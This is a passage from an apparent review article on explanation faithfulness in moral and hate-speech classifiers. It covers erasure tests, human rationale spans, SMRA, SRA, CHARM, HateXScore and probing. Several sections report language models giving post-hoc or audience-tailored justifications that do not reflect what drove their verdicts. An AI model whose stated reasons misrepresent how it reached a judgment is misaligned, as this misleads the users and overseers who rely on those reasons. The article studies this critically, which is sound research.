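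The opposite happened on a test of reading comprehension. DeYoung and colleagues used LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes words from a text and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. The words LIME picked matched people's choices only slightly better than random words did (0.208 against 0.186), but removing them lowered the probability of the predicted answer by 0.213, compared with 0.029 for random words. LIME's words therefore influenced the answer, although few people would have chosen them. Comprehensiveness, which measures this drop in probability, does favor LIME, because LIME also works by deleting words.

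### What a model makes of half a sentence

Removing "lied about it" leaves "They took our wages and", which is unlike the complete sentences a classifier sees in training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) gives the usual objection that the prediction may change because the text is strange rather than because it has lost important information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, removing the words must be what lowered the probability, because nothing else changed. They are concerned with what determines the model's response to a fragment. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a test that replaces the word with a placeholder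 symbol. The score then depends on how the classifier responds to the placeholder, which never appeared in its training. That response comes largely from accidents such as the random numbers the classifier started with. Two classifiers trained on the same data could therefore give different faithfulness scores for the same word, for reasons unrelated to what they learned about it.

Their remedy is to add a fragment of each training text to the training data, with the same label and a random 5% to 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and Hase and colleagues report drastic differences in the faithfulness scores. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar method, hiding random words in half of the training examples, and also checks whether the cut-up texts are still unusual for the model before measuring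 anything.

This solution can teach the classifier to guess from words that contain no evidence. If only "They" and "and" survive from the sentence about wages, for example, the copy still has the label "cheating". The solution also requires retraining the model, which rules out most commercial ones. None of the moral or hate speech classifiers discussed below seems to have had this training, so their faithfulness scores could partly reflect how they respond to strange text. Comparing two versions of the same classifier helps a little, because both receive similar fragments, but the random starting point can still affect each differently.

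### Training a classifier to attend to moral spans

Vargas and colleagues used the moral spans people had highlighted as training data in a method they call Supervised Moral Rationale Attention (SMRA). It works on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each word by mixing in information from the other words, and attention weights are the proportions in this mixture. To classify a comment, the network also builds a summary of the whole text, and the attention weights in that summary roughly indicate which words contributed to it.

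SMRA trains the classifier to get the label right and to put its attention on the words that a person highlighted:

Total error = label error + α × attention error

The attention error is the average squared difference between each word's attention weight and its human mark, which is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. The weights add up to 1. If a person highlighted "lied about it" in an eight-word sentence and the classifier spread its attention evenly over all the words, the attention error would be 0.30. If the classifier instead put a third of its attention on each highlighted word, the error would be 0.17, the lowest possible value. Comments without moral spans contribute only a label error.

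The setting α determines how much the spans count. The only value Vargas and colleagues report is an attention weight of 0.001. If this is α, the spans would add about 0.0003 to the total error in the example, compared with a label error of 0.69 for a classifier that guesses between two labels. The spans could still have some influence later in training, once the label error is very small, but their weight would be very low.

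The experiments used BERTimbau, a network built for Portuguese, and mBERT, which covers many languages. Both are much smaller than current chatbots. Each was trained with and without the spans on 80% of the comments in HateBRMoralXplain. Another 10% (700 comments) served as the test set.

| Task and network | Spans in training | Macro F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
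| Hate speech, BERTimbau | No | 0.903 | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Hate speech, BERTimbau | Yes | 0.911 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Hate speech, mBERT | No | 0.501 | 0.819 | 0.883 | 0.011 | 0.138 |
| Hate speech, mBERT | Yes | 0.504 | 0.837 | 0.895 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Moral category, BERTimbau | No | 0.757 | 0.235 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.055 |
| Moral category, BERTimbau | Yes | 0.772 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.056 |
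| Moral category, mBERT | No | 0.197 | 0.727 | 0.966 | 0.642 | 0.085 |
| Moral category, mBERT | Yes | 0.170 | 0.740 | 0.966 | 0.630 | 0.100 |

The main result is for BERTimbau on hate speech, where macro F1 rose by 0.008. The accuracy figures in the same table amount to 632 correct comments without the spans and 638 with them. The text of the paper gives a rise in accuracy of 0.0004, which is less than a third of one comment, so the table is more likely to be right. Vargas and colleagues report a single result for each version. When another team trained the same network on the same comments five times from different random starting points, macro F1 had a standard deviation of 0.008, so a gain of this size could easily be luck.

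Overlap with the human spans rose by 0.074, but the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Sufficiency improved by 0.023 and comprehensiveness worsened by 0.020. The simplest reading is that the highlighted words became slightly better at supporting the label on their own, and so did the rest of the comment. Vargas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the explanations became more concise while remaining faithful, but neither score measures how many words were highlighted.

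For moral categories, BERTimbau's comprehensiveness rose by 0.061 and its sufficiency stayed about the same, which is better evidence of a gain in faithfulness. But span training made mBERT worse. It got every moral category right for 148 comments, down from 189, and both faithfulness measures deteriorated. The claim that SMRA "consistently improves performance" is therefore too strong.

The most revealing result is for mBERT on hate speech without training on human-highlighted spans. Its IOU F1 was 0.82, higher than BERTimbau's, but its accuracy was only 53%, close to chance. Removing the words it highlighted lowered the probability by only 0.011. By these measures, the highlighted words were highly plausible but had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Anyone who saw only the overlap score would think mBERT understood the comments better than BERTimbau did.

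### Scores that can't all be right

The high overlap of mBERT without span training may come partly from comments in which people highlighted nothing. Vargas and colleagues don't explain how they scored such comments. If they counted these as perfect matches whenever the classifier also highlighted nothing, it could get a high score without identifying any moral evidence.

The scores for moral categories have a more definite problem. As explained in the discussion of overlap measures, BERTimbau's token F1 of 0.966 after span training is too high for its IOU F1 of 0.24. Under the paper's formulas, a token F1 that high requires about 90% of the comments to pass the overlap threshold (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2/3 = 0.967). Both versions of mBERT also have IOU F1 scores that are too low for their token F1 scores, at 0.73 and 0.74. BERTimbau's two scores without span training are compatible only if nearly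 all the comments that failed the threshold came very close to it.

The hate speech scores pass this check but fail another. After span training, mBERT's IOU F1 was 0.8366 and BERTimbau's was 0.8355. Two different shares of the same 700 comments, or of any fixed selection from them, would differ by at least 1/700, or 0.0014. These scores differ by only 0.0011, so the program must have calculated something other than the printed formula.

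The paper may have used the original version of IOU F1, in which DeYoung and colleagues count matches between separate stretches of highlighted text and then combine precision and recall. If the scoring program treated every highlighted word as its own stretch, a classifier could mark all six words of a human span and get no credit, because each word would cover only a sixth of it. IOU F1 would then be low and token F1 high, as they are for BERTimbau's moral categories.

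But this wouldn't explain why three of the four moral classifiers have a token F1 of 0.966, including one that wasn't trained on spans. One of those three gets all the moral categories right in 72% of comments and another in 21%. A score that hardly changes between such different classifiers probably reflects the test data or the scoring program. Vargas and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to check which. Until someone does, these scores can't be used as evidence that span training works.

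### Offensive spans and moral spans

SMRA adapts Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) described in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained classifiers on the words that people had highlighted in HateXplain and HateBRXplain. SRA adds the same two kinds of error, but α is usually 10, and the highlighted words show why a post is offensive without referring to moral categories.

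Vargas and colleagues conclude that SMRA agrees more closely with people than SRA does, because it has a higher IOU F1 on the Brazilian comments (0.836 against 0.716). But SMRA was scored against the moral spans people marked and SRA against the offensive ones, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

The scoring also seems to differ. Before any training on spans, BERTimbau had an IOU F1 of 0.76 in one study and 0 in the other. The studies took the attention weights from different layers of the network, which might explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. SRA gained about 0.72 over its own starting point, and SMRA gained 0.07 over its own. Both sets of spans cover the same 7,000 comments, so it would be easy to compare the classifiers fairly by scoring each one on both sets with the same program.

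The faithfulness scores are somewhat easier to compare because they don't depend on human spans. These are the results for BERTimbau on hate speech. After the classifier makes a prediction, SHAP, like LIME, estimates how much each word contributed to it.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SMRA | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| SRA | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| LIME, without span training | 0.909 | 0.024 |
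| SHAP, without span training | 0.846 | 0.022 |

SRA's negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident when it had only the highlighted words. Vargas and colleagues count this against SRA as a sign of inconsistency, while Eilertsen and colleagues, who include Vargas, suggest that the rest of the text had distracted the classifier. The second explanation seems natural for insults, which are often more obviously offensive alone than within a longer comment. The higher confidence could also be an effect of giving the classifier unfamiliar text. In any case, the difference of 0.036 is small, and removing SRA's words had about three times as much effect as removing SMRA's.

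LIME and SHAP did far better than either on comprehensiveness. The methods may not have removed the same number of words, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, testing an ordinary classifier would probably reveal more about which words drove a prediction than training one to attend to the words people choose.

The English results show the effect of span training most clearly, because Eilertsen and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 100. IOU F1 rose from 0.02 to 0.57, while macro F1 stayed roughly the same. With α at 10, SRA's macro F1 was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for a standard BERT classifier from an earlier study. SRA's attention overlapped about four times as much with the words people chose (an IOU F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.13), but removing the highlighted words affected its predictions slightly less (a comprehensiveness of 0.417, compared with 0.447).

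One of their examples is a post that compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labeled it hate speech. Without span training, the classifier spread its attention over fairly neutral words and gave "hate speech" a probability of 7%. With span training, it focused on the comparison, as the annotators had, and the probability rose to 39%. But it still gave "offensive" 60%, so it mislabeled the post despite highlighting the right words.

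BERT's design helps explain how attention can change so much while the predictions change so little. The model has 144 sets of attention weights, known as heads, and SRA usually trains just one of them on the human spans. The classifier can learn to produce human-like weights in that head while its choice of label depends mostly on the other 143. By the later layers, each word's representation also contains information from the rest of the text, so attention to "lied" isn't necessarily attention to that word alone.

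Eilertsen and colleagues also report that macro F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.80 when they left out 335 English test posts whose labels seemed inconsistent. They found these posts by analysing the classifier's predictions, and the accuracy figures imply that the classifier got about 300 of them wrong. Removing them would raise the score whether or not the human labels were mistaken. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the posts may reflect legitimate disagreement.

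### Spans that feed into the prediction

CHARM, the classifier that Fu and Rizoiu built on Llama 3.1 8B, uses the predicted spans more directly. It first learns to estimate the probability that a person would highlight each word. A small penalty for sudden changes in probability between neighbouring words encourages it to mark whole phrases. CHARM then blends these probabilities with its ordinary attention and uses the result to weight each word in its representation of the text. The moral labels depend on that representation, so words the model highlights should normally have more influence on its answer.

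The results fit this expectation. On the MFTCXplain tweets, span training greatly increased overlap with human spans, raised comprehensiveness from 0.04 to 0.25, and lowered sufficiency from 0.20 to 0.02. After span training, removing the highlighted words clearly affected the model's predictions, while keeping only those words barely affected them. This is the best evidence so far that training on moral spans can make highlights more faithful.

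Fu and Rizoiu measure the probability of the correct label, while the other studies use the label the model predicted. When the model gets a text badly wrong, the correct label's probability is already low and can't fall much further. Fu and Rizoiu give no scores for random words, and they don't explain how the version without span training selected its highlights. If it used the same selector without training it, its poor scores show that an untrained selector picks unimportant words, which is to be expected.

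To find out what each part of CHARM contributes, Fu and Rizoiu removed the parts one at a time, a procedure known as an ablation. These are the results of removing span training:

| Texts | F1 without spans | F1 with spans | AUC without spans | AUC with spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTCXplain tweets, ten categories | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
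| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Moral rules behind chatbot replies | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Short stories of moral violations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random text that has a label than to a random text that doesn't. F1 also depends on the cut-off above which the model applies the label. Span training raised F1 by up to 0.07 but never raised AUC by more than 0.01. The model was therefore hardly any better at identifying which texts expressed a moral concern, and most of the gain in F1 came from where the cut-offs fell. Fu and Rizoiu chose the cut-offs on separate validation texts, so span training may have helped those cut-offs work on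 new texts, or they may have worked better by chance.

The largest gain, on the stories of moral violations, could well be due to chance because there are only 132 of these stories. When Fu and Rizoiu split them into different training and test sets, CHARM's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.048.

Another part of CHARM often mattered more than the spans for unfamiliar kinds of text. This part scores each text with a dictionary of words about cooperation, including those for family, group and property. Without it, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the stories. Removing the spans lowered these scores by 0.01 and 0.07.

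Fu and Rizoiu also removed MFTCXplain from the training data, which lowered average F1 across nine test sets from 0.57 to 0.54. They see this as confirmation that its richer annotations are valuable, but removing the dataset takes away its tweets, moral labels and hate speech labels along with its spans, so the result is weak evidence about the spans. On the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.77 without MFTCXplain.

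### What span labels add as training data

Across these studies, span labels mainly teach a classifier to highlight the words that people highlight, and add little to its accuracy. Their effect on faithfulness seems to depend on how the classifier uses them. The gain was clear in CHARM, where the predicted spans help determine the answer, and doubtful in SRA and SMRA, where the labels only guide some of the attention weights.

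Even the small gains in label accuracy may not come from the moral information in the spans. Any extra training task can keep a network from fitting its training labels too closely. To test this, researchers could train one classifier on the real spans and another on spans of the same length in random places. If label accuracy improved equally in both, the annotators' choice of words would not have contributed to the gain. This control is particularly worthwhile because random highlights did so well on HateXplain in the study by Muscato and colleagues. Researchers should also train each version from several random starting points, since the gains are about as small as the variation between runs.

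A stricter design for producing faithful highlights has one part of the system select words and a second part assign the label after seeing only those words. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction. The restriction can reduce accuracy. On film reviews, their best such system had a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for a classifier that could read the full text. The first part might also determine a label by itself and then select words that convey it to the second. The highlights would then show what determined the final label but not why the first part selected them. Training the first part on human moral spans could help it select real evidence.

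Annotation time also matters. DeYoung and colleagues cite research in which asking annotators for a rationale added little work on some tasks. But marking moral spans probably takes longer, because annotators must find separate evidence for up to three categories. A team that only wants more accurate labels may well do better to spend that time labeling more comments, especially for rare categories such as "authority". None of these studies compares these two uses of annotators' time.

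Span training is easier to justify when people will read the highlights, for example when a moderator needs to find the offensive part of a long post. But the moderator should know whether the highlighted words drove the prediction. If a classifier flags a harmless comment because of a politician's name but highlights the rudest word, the moderator may accept a mistake they would have caught if they had seen the real reason.

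## What a model's stated reasons tell a reader

A highlighted word can be useful to a moderator even if it didn't cause the prediction. Suppose a system flags a post because it names a certain politician, but highlights "idiot" as the reason. The moderator can still decide that calling a politician an idiot isn't hate speech under the platform's rules, and overturn the decision. But because the highlight doesn't show the real reason, she won't expect the system to flag a polite post about the same politician.

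A model's stated reason can make its judgement transparent in two senses. Readers can inspect and contest the reason, or they can learn what produced the judgement. They can contest a reason even if it had no effect on the judgement, since a bad argument is bad either way. To predict the model's next judgement, however, they need to know what produced this one.

### From a shared reason to a shared cause

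A model that gives the same reason as people may not have reached its verdict for that reason. When people say it was wrong to leave the sister's cat unfed because the narrator had promised to feed it, the promise is usually what made them think so. If a model gives the same verdict and reason, readers may infer that the promise probably produced its verdict too.

Inferring how a model reached a judgment from the reasons it states is an argument by analogy with people. It assumes that people's stated reasons usually report what led them to their judgments, and that a model's reasons come about in much the same way. Both assumptions are open to doubt, the second more than the first.

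Language models learn from many texts in which people explain their verdicts. People often write "He broke his promise" after condemning someone who broke one, so a model would probably write it whether or not the promise affected its verdict. The stated reason is therefore weak evidence that the promise mattered. Models may also fit their reasons to their audience. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

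### Whether people judge for the reasons they give

Some psychologists doubt that people's own reasons explain their verdicts. In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy gave students stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts. In the best-known one, a brother and sister sleep together once on holiday, use contraception and keep it secret. Many students condemned this and gave reasons such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out those reasons, students often dropped them but kept the verdict. Haidt later argued that moral judgement usually begins with a quick intuition, and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

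Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many participants didn't believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed. Someone who still expects harm has a reason to object, even if the interviewer won't accept it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that people who endorse a principle when a researcher shows it to them may not have used it to reach their judgment. Many of their participants endorsed a principle about harm without mentioning it themselves or applying it consistently.

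That reply also applies to models, since a model can cite a principle it didn't use. Dumbfounding shows that a sincere annotator can be wrong about what led to a label, but not that annotators generally invent their reasons. The sibling story was designed to rule out the usual reasons, while most benchmark items are ordinary cases with an obvious reason. None of the moral span datasets tests whether annotators are wrong about their reasons. Researchers could do so by hiding the highlighted words from a second group of people and checking whether their labels change, much like the tests already run on classifiers.

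If annotators often choose a label first and justify it afterwards, a model that matches their reasons may have learned how people defend moral verdicts rather than how they reach them. Readers could still contest the model's reasons.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. An explanation written after the verdict therefore can't have produced the verdict, although the consideration it mentions may have. Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, so researchers have compared answers written in the two orders.

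In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. They told the models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half about consequences and half about duties, rights or fairness. Reasons written before the decision tended to be about duties, while those written afterwards tended to be about consequences.

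A reader who sees only one of these accounts would be misled about how stable the model's reasons are. The experiment can't show which account is more accurate, because changing the order may also change how the model decides. Some choices also fit more than one category. Saving a boy instead of an elderly man could count as maximising years of life, a reason about consequences, or as protecting the vulnerable, which Samway and colleagues class with duties.

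Asking a model for its explanation before its verdict can also change the verdict. In one experiment in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts. When the models judged the full set of posts three times with the same prompt, their answers varied on only 8.3%. Posts with less stable verdicts were overrepresented among the 100, which accounts for some of the difference.

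Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, also found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can affect whether the answer is correct. Six OpenAI models answered 60.8% of moral questions correctly when they reasoned in four steps and could draw on any moral theory. Their accuracy fell to 53.4% when they had to keep to one theory, about the same as without the steps.

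Reasoning models can also settle on a verdict long before they state it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,819 traces from three such models and found early commitment in 58.3% of them, ranging from 51.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for QwQ-32B. They counted a trace if it took a side in the first third of its analysis, after any summary of the post but before properly considering both parties. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the traces, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 87% of a sample. But its input included the final verdict, which may have made early remarks look more decisive than they were.

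The rest of the reasoning may still affect the verdict after a model commits early, just as a judge may form a first impression and then test it. The study doesn't report how often a model abandoned its early view. A more direct test would be to cut each trace off after the first third and ask the model for a verdict. If that verdict nearly always matched the one from the full trace, the remaining two thirds would have made little difference.

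Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models' explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations". Part of their evidence is that explanations sounded more confident when the post was in the third person. But the balance of confident over hesitant words rose by only 0.082 per 100 words, and an explanation can change in tone while giving the same reasons.

In a more persuasive example, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the models blamed him, describing him as paternalistic, judgmental or overstepping. His behavior was the same in both versions, and none of the passages the paper quotes mentions the new sentence.

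The man could dispute the charge of paternalism, but he wouldn't learn from the model's stated reasons that a less defensive ending might have cleared him. The case was unusually unstable, with 26 changed verdicts across its versions, so the new sentence may not fully explain the result.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) checks whether models' reasons match their choices. It sorts the responses of 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Nearly all the models mostly gave reasons from the two highest stages, while most adults reason at the fourth, which centres on law and social order. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. This mismatch may not show that the models copied their reasons, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasoning rather than their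 choices. It is doubtful that a choice has a stage of its own, since someone might refuse to steal out of fear of prison or out of respect for other people's rights.

### Masking the words an explanation quotes

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, apply an erasure test to explanations written in ordinary prose. Their score is the average of four parts:

- **Conclusion:** does the explanation state whether the post is hateful?
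- **Quotation:** how much does the model's probability of "hateful" change when the program masks the words that the explanation quotes?
- **Target:** does the explanation name a protected group, such as a religion or race?
- **Consistency:** do the quotation and target results fit the verdict?

They tested seven models on six datasets. These are some of the results for HateCheck, whose posts are mostly explicit:

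| Model | Accuracy | Target score | Quotation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.889 | 0.813 |
| Llama 8B | 0.927 | 0.858 | 0.751 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.832 | 0.822 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.704 | 0.567 | 0.096 |

Mistral was slightly more accurate than Qwen and named a group about as often, but its quotation score was only a quarter of Qwen's, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. Gemma may have scored low simply because it called nearly every post hateful, as its accuracy and F1 suggest. Masking a few words could then hardly change its answer.

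For a "hateful" verdict, the quotation score is how much masking the quotation changes the probability, in either direction, so a quotation can get credit even if masking it makes the post seem more hateful. For a "not hateful" verdict, the score is 1 minus the change, so quoting irrelevant words earns a high score. Yet the printed consistency rule requires the score for these verdicts to be below 0.3.

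GPT-4o's results on another dataset, HASOC, can't have come from these formulas. Its consistency score was 0.949, but only 52.7% of its explanations named a protected group. A "hateful" verdict counts as consistent only if the explanation names a group, so at least 42% of the explanations must have been consistent "not hateful" ones, with quotation scores below 0.3. The average quotation score would then be at most 0.70, but the reported average is 0.85. The program probably applied the 0.3 threshold to the raw change in probability.

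The rules may not have worked as described for quotations either. An explanation that quotes the whole post is supposed to get a quotation score of 0, but in one published example, the explanation quotes all three words of the post "hate white people" and gets full marks.

To check the scores, three people rated 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. Their agreement on the quotations, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.758, and it was 0.783 with the program included as a fourth rater. But the raters could judge only whether the quoted words looked influential, so their agreement can't confirm that the program measured actual influence.

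Hu and Lee see the score as a way to find doubtful labels, and it seems more useful for that. When a model disagreed with a dataset's label, the raters sided with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, but only 22.7% otherwise. The raters had read the explanations, though, so a well-written one may have persuaded them to accept a mistaken verdict.

An explanation can score high and still be wrong. One post reads, "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." It seems to be a joke at the expense of the Ku Klux Klan, and its label is "not hateful". A model called it hateful, explaining that "white trash" demeans white people, and the explanation scored 1.0. Masking "white trash" can show that the model relied on those words, but not that it did so because they demean a protected group. It might have learned only that they often appear in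 hateful posts.

### Looking for moral theories inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between reading a text and answering. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a question is about rules or consequences. If the probe succeeds on new material, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means pushing the activations in the direction the probe found, and seeing whether the answer changes.

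*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) probed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each moral scenario came with one question about a rule and another about outcomes. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B told the two kinds of question apart perfectly on a test set with familiar wording. With new wording, it classified 19 of 32 items (59%) correctly. Guessing would get about 16 right, so this could easily be luck. A hand-made keyword list got 75%.

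Steering had a clearer effect, moving Qwen's balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" more than twice as far as steering in random directions did, so the direction the probe found can influence verdicts. But the experiment varied how the question was asked, and Shi warns that a model can distinguish two ways of asking without adopting a moral theory. The experiment doesn't show that a model which cites a rule used that rule to reach its verdict.

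Huang and colleagues examine the reasons models give more directly. They had models reason about each case in four steps, and a scoring model divided 100 points among five moral theories for each step. The highest-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. A probe then predicted the division of points from the models' activations, with an error 17% to 22% lower than a baseline given only the step number. This improvement is modest, and the probe predicts only how the scoring model classified the text. If a model has just written about duties, its activations will presumably carry some trace of them, whether or not duties determine its verdict.

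The points themselves are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the scoring model's points and human ones, where 1 means the same proportions. But a score like this is easy to get when the points are spread across many theories. If one rater gives the five theories 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, and another gives the same numbers in a random order, the average similarity is 0.80.

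None of these probing studies tests a stated reason directly. To do that, researchers would have to find the activations that represent a particular consideration, such as the promise to the sister, and suppress them. If the model then stopped condemning the neglect of the cat but still condemned cruelty that involved no promise, that would be good evidence that the promise affected its judgment.

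### What readers notice

Even a faithful explanation helps only if readers can spot its faults. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 800 participants could do so. Each saw an image with a short moral scenario, followed by a model's reasoning and verdict. Some explanations were left intact, and others were given one kind of error: a missing premise or step that mattered, a contradiction within the reasoning, or an invented fact about the scenario. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how far they agreed with the verdict and would trust the system with similar scenarios.

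| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some participants reported errors where there were none, so the figures for planted errors include some false alarms. Subtracting the 15.5% false-alarm rate leaves 24 percentage points for omissions, compared with 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented facts. The researchers asked everyone directly about errors, so people reading casually would probably notice fewer. Some participants may have noticed an omitted step but not reported it because they thought it was too obvious to need stating.

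Trust and agreement with the verdict were closely correlated (0.82). People who missed an error gave almost the same ratings as people who read an intact explanation (4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust), while those who noticed one gave 3.30 and 1.99. People who dislike a verdict may look harder for errors, but finding an error may also make them agree with the verdict less, so these results don't prove that agreement makes people careless.

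Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but had almost no effect on agreement or trust. These averages seem to include the intact explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

Another model can check an explanation, but it often misses omissions. Six models detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Prompting the models specifically to look for omissions raised detection to 90%, but also produced false alarms on half of the intact explanations. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in model-written explanations with no planted errors.

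### What a highlighted span leaves out

A highlighted span shows only what the model cited. It can omit something that influenced the model's answer, such as the politician's name, or something that should have influenced it but didn't, such as a threat later in the same post. In both cases, the words the model highlighted may exactly match those a person highlighted.

Free text can add background that isn't in the post, such as why "ginger" can be a slur against people with red hair. But Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) found in *HARM* that existing reward models, which score answers for use in training, gave lower scores to explanations with more context about the stereotype behind a post. Training a model on these scores could teach it to leave out context that readers need.

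Benchmark builders could change the uncited parts of a text to find considerations that affected a model's answer but that it didn't cite. In the politician example, they could replace his name with another in both polite and rude posts and see whether the flags change.

To find considerations that a model should have mentioned, somebody has to list them in advance. Hu and Lee can detect a missing target group because they start with a list of protected groups, and expert rubrics play a similar role for moral dilemmas. Researchers who build span datasets could get some of the same benefit by also asking annotators what would have to be different for them to change their label. An annotator who answers "if the sister had asked a neighbour to feed the cat" names a fact that can't be highlighted because it isn't in the text, and gives researchers a new case to test the model on.
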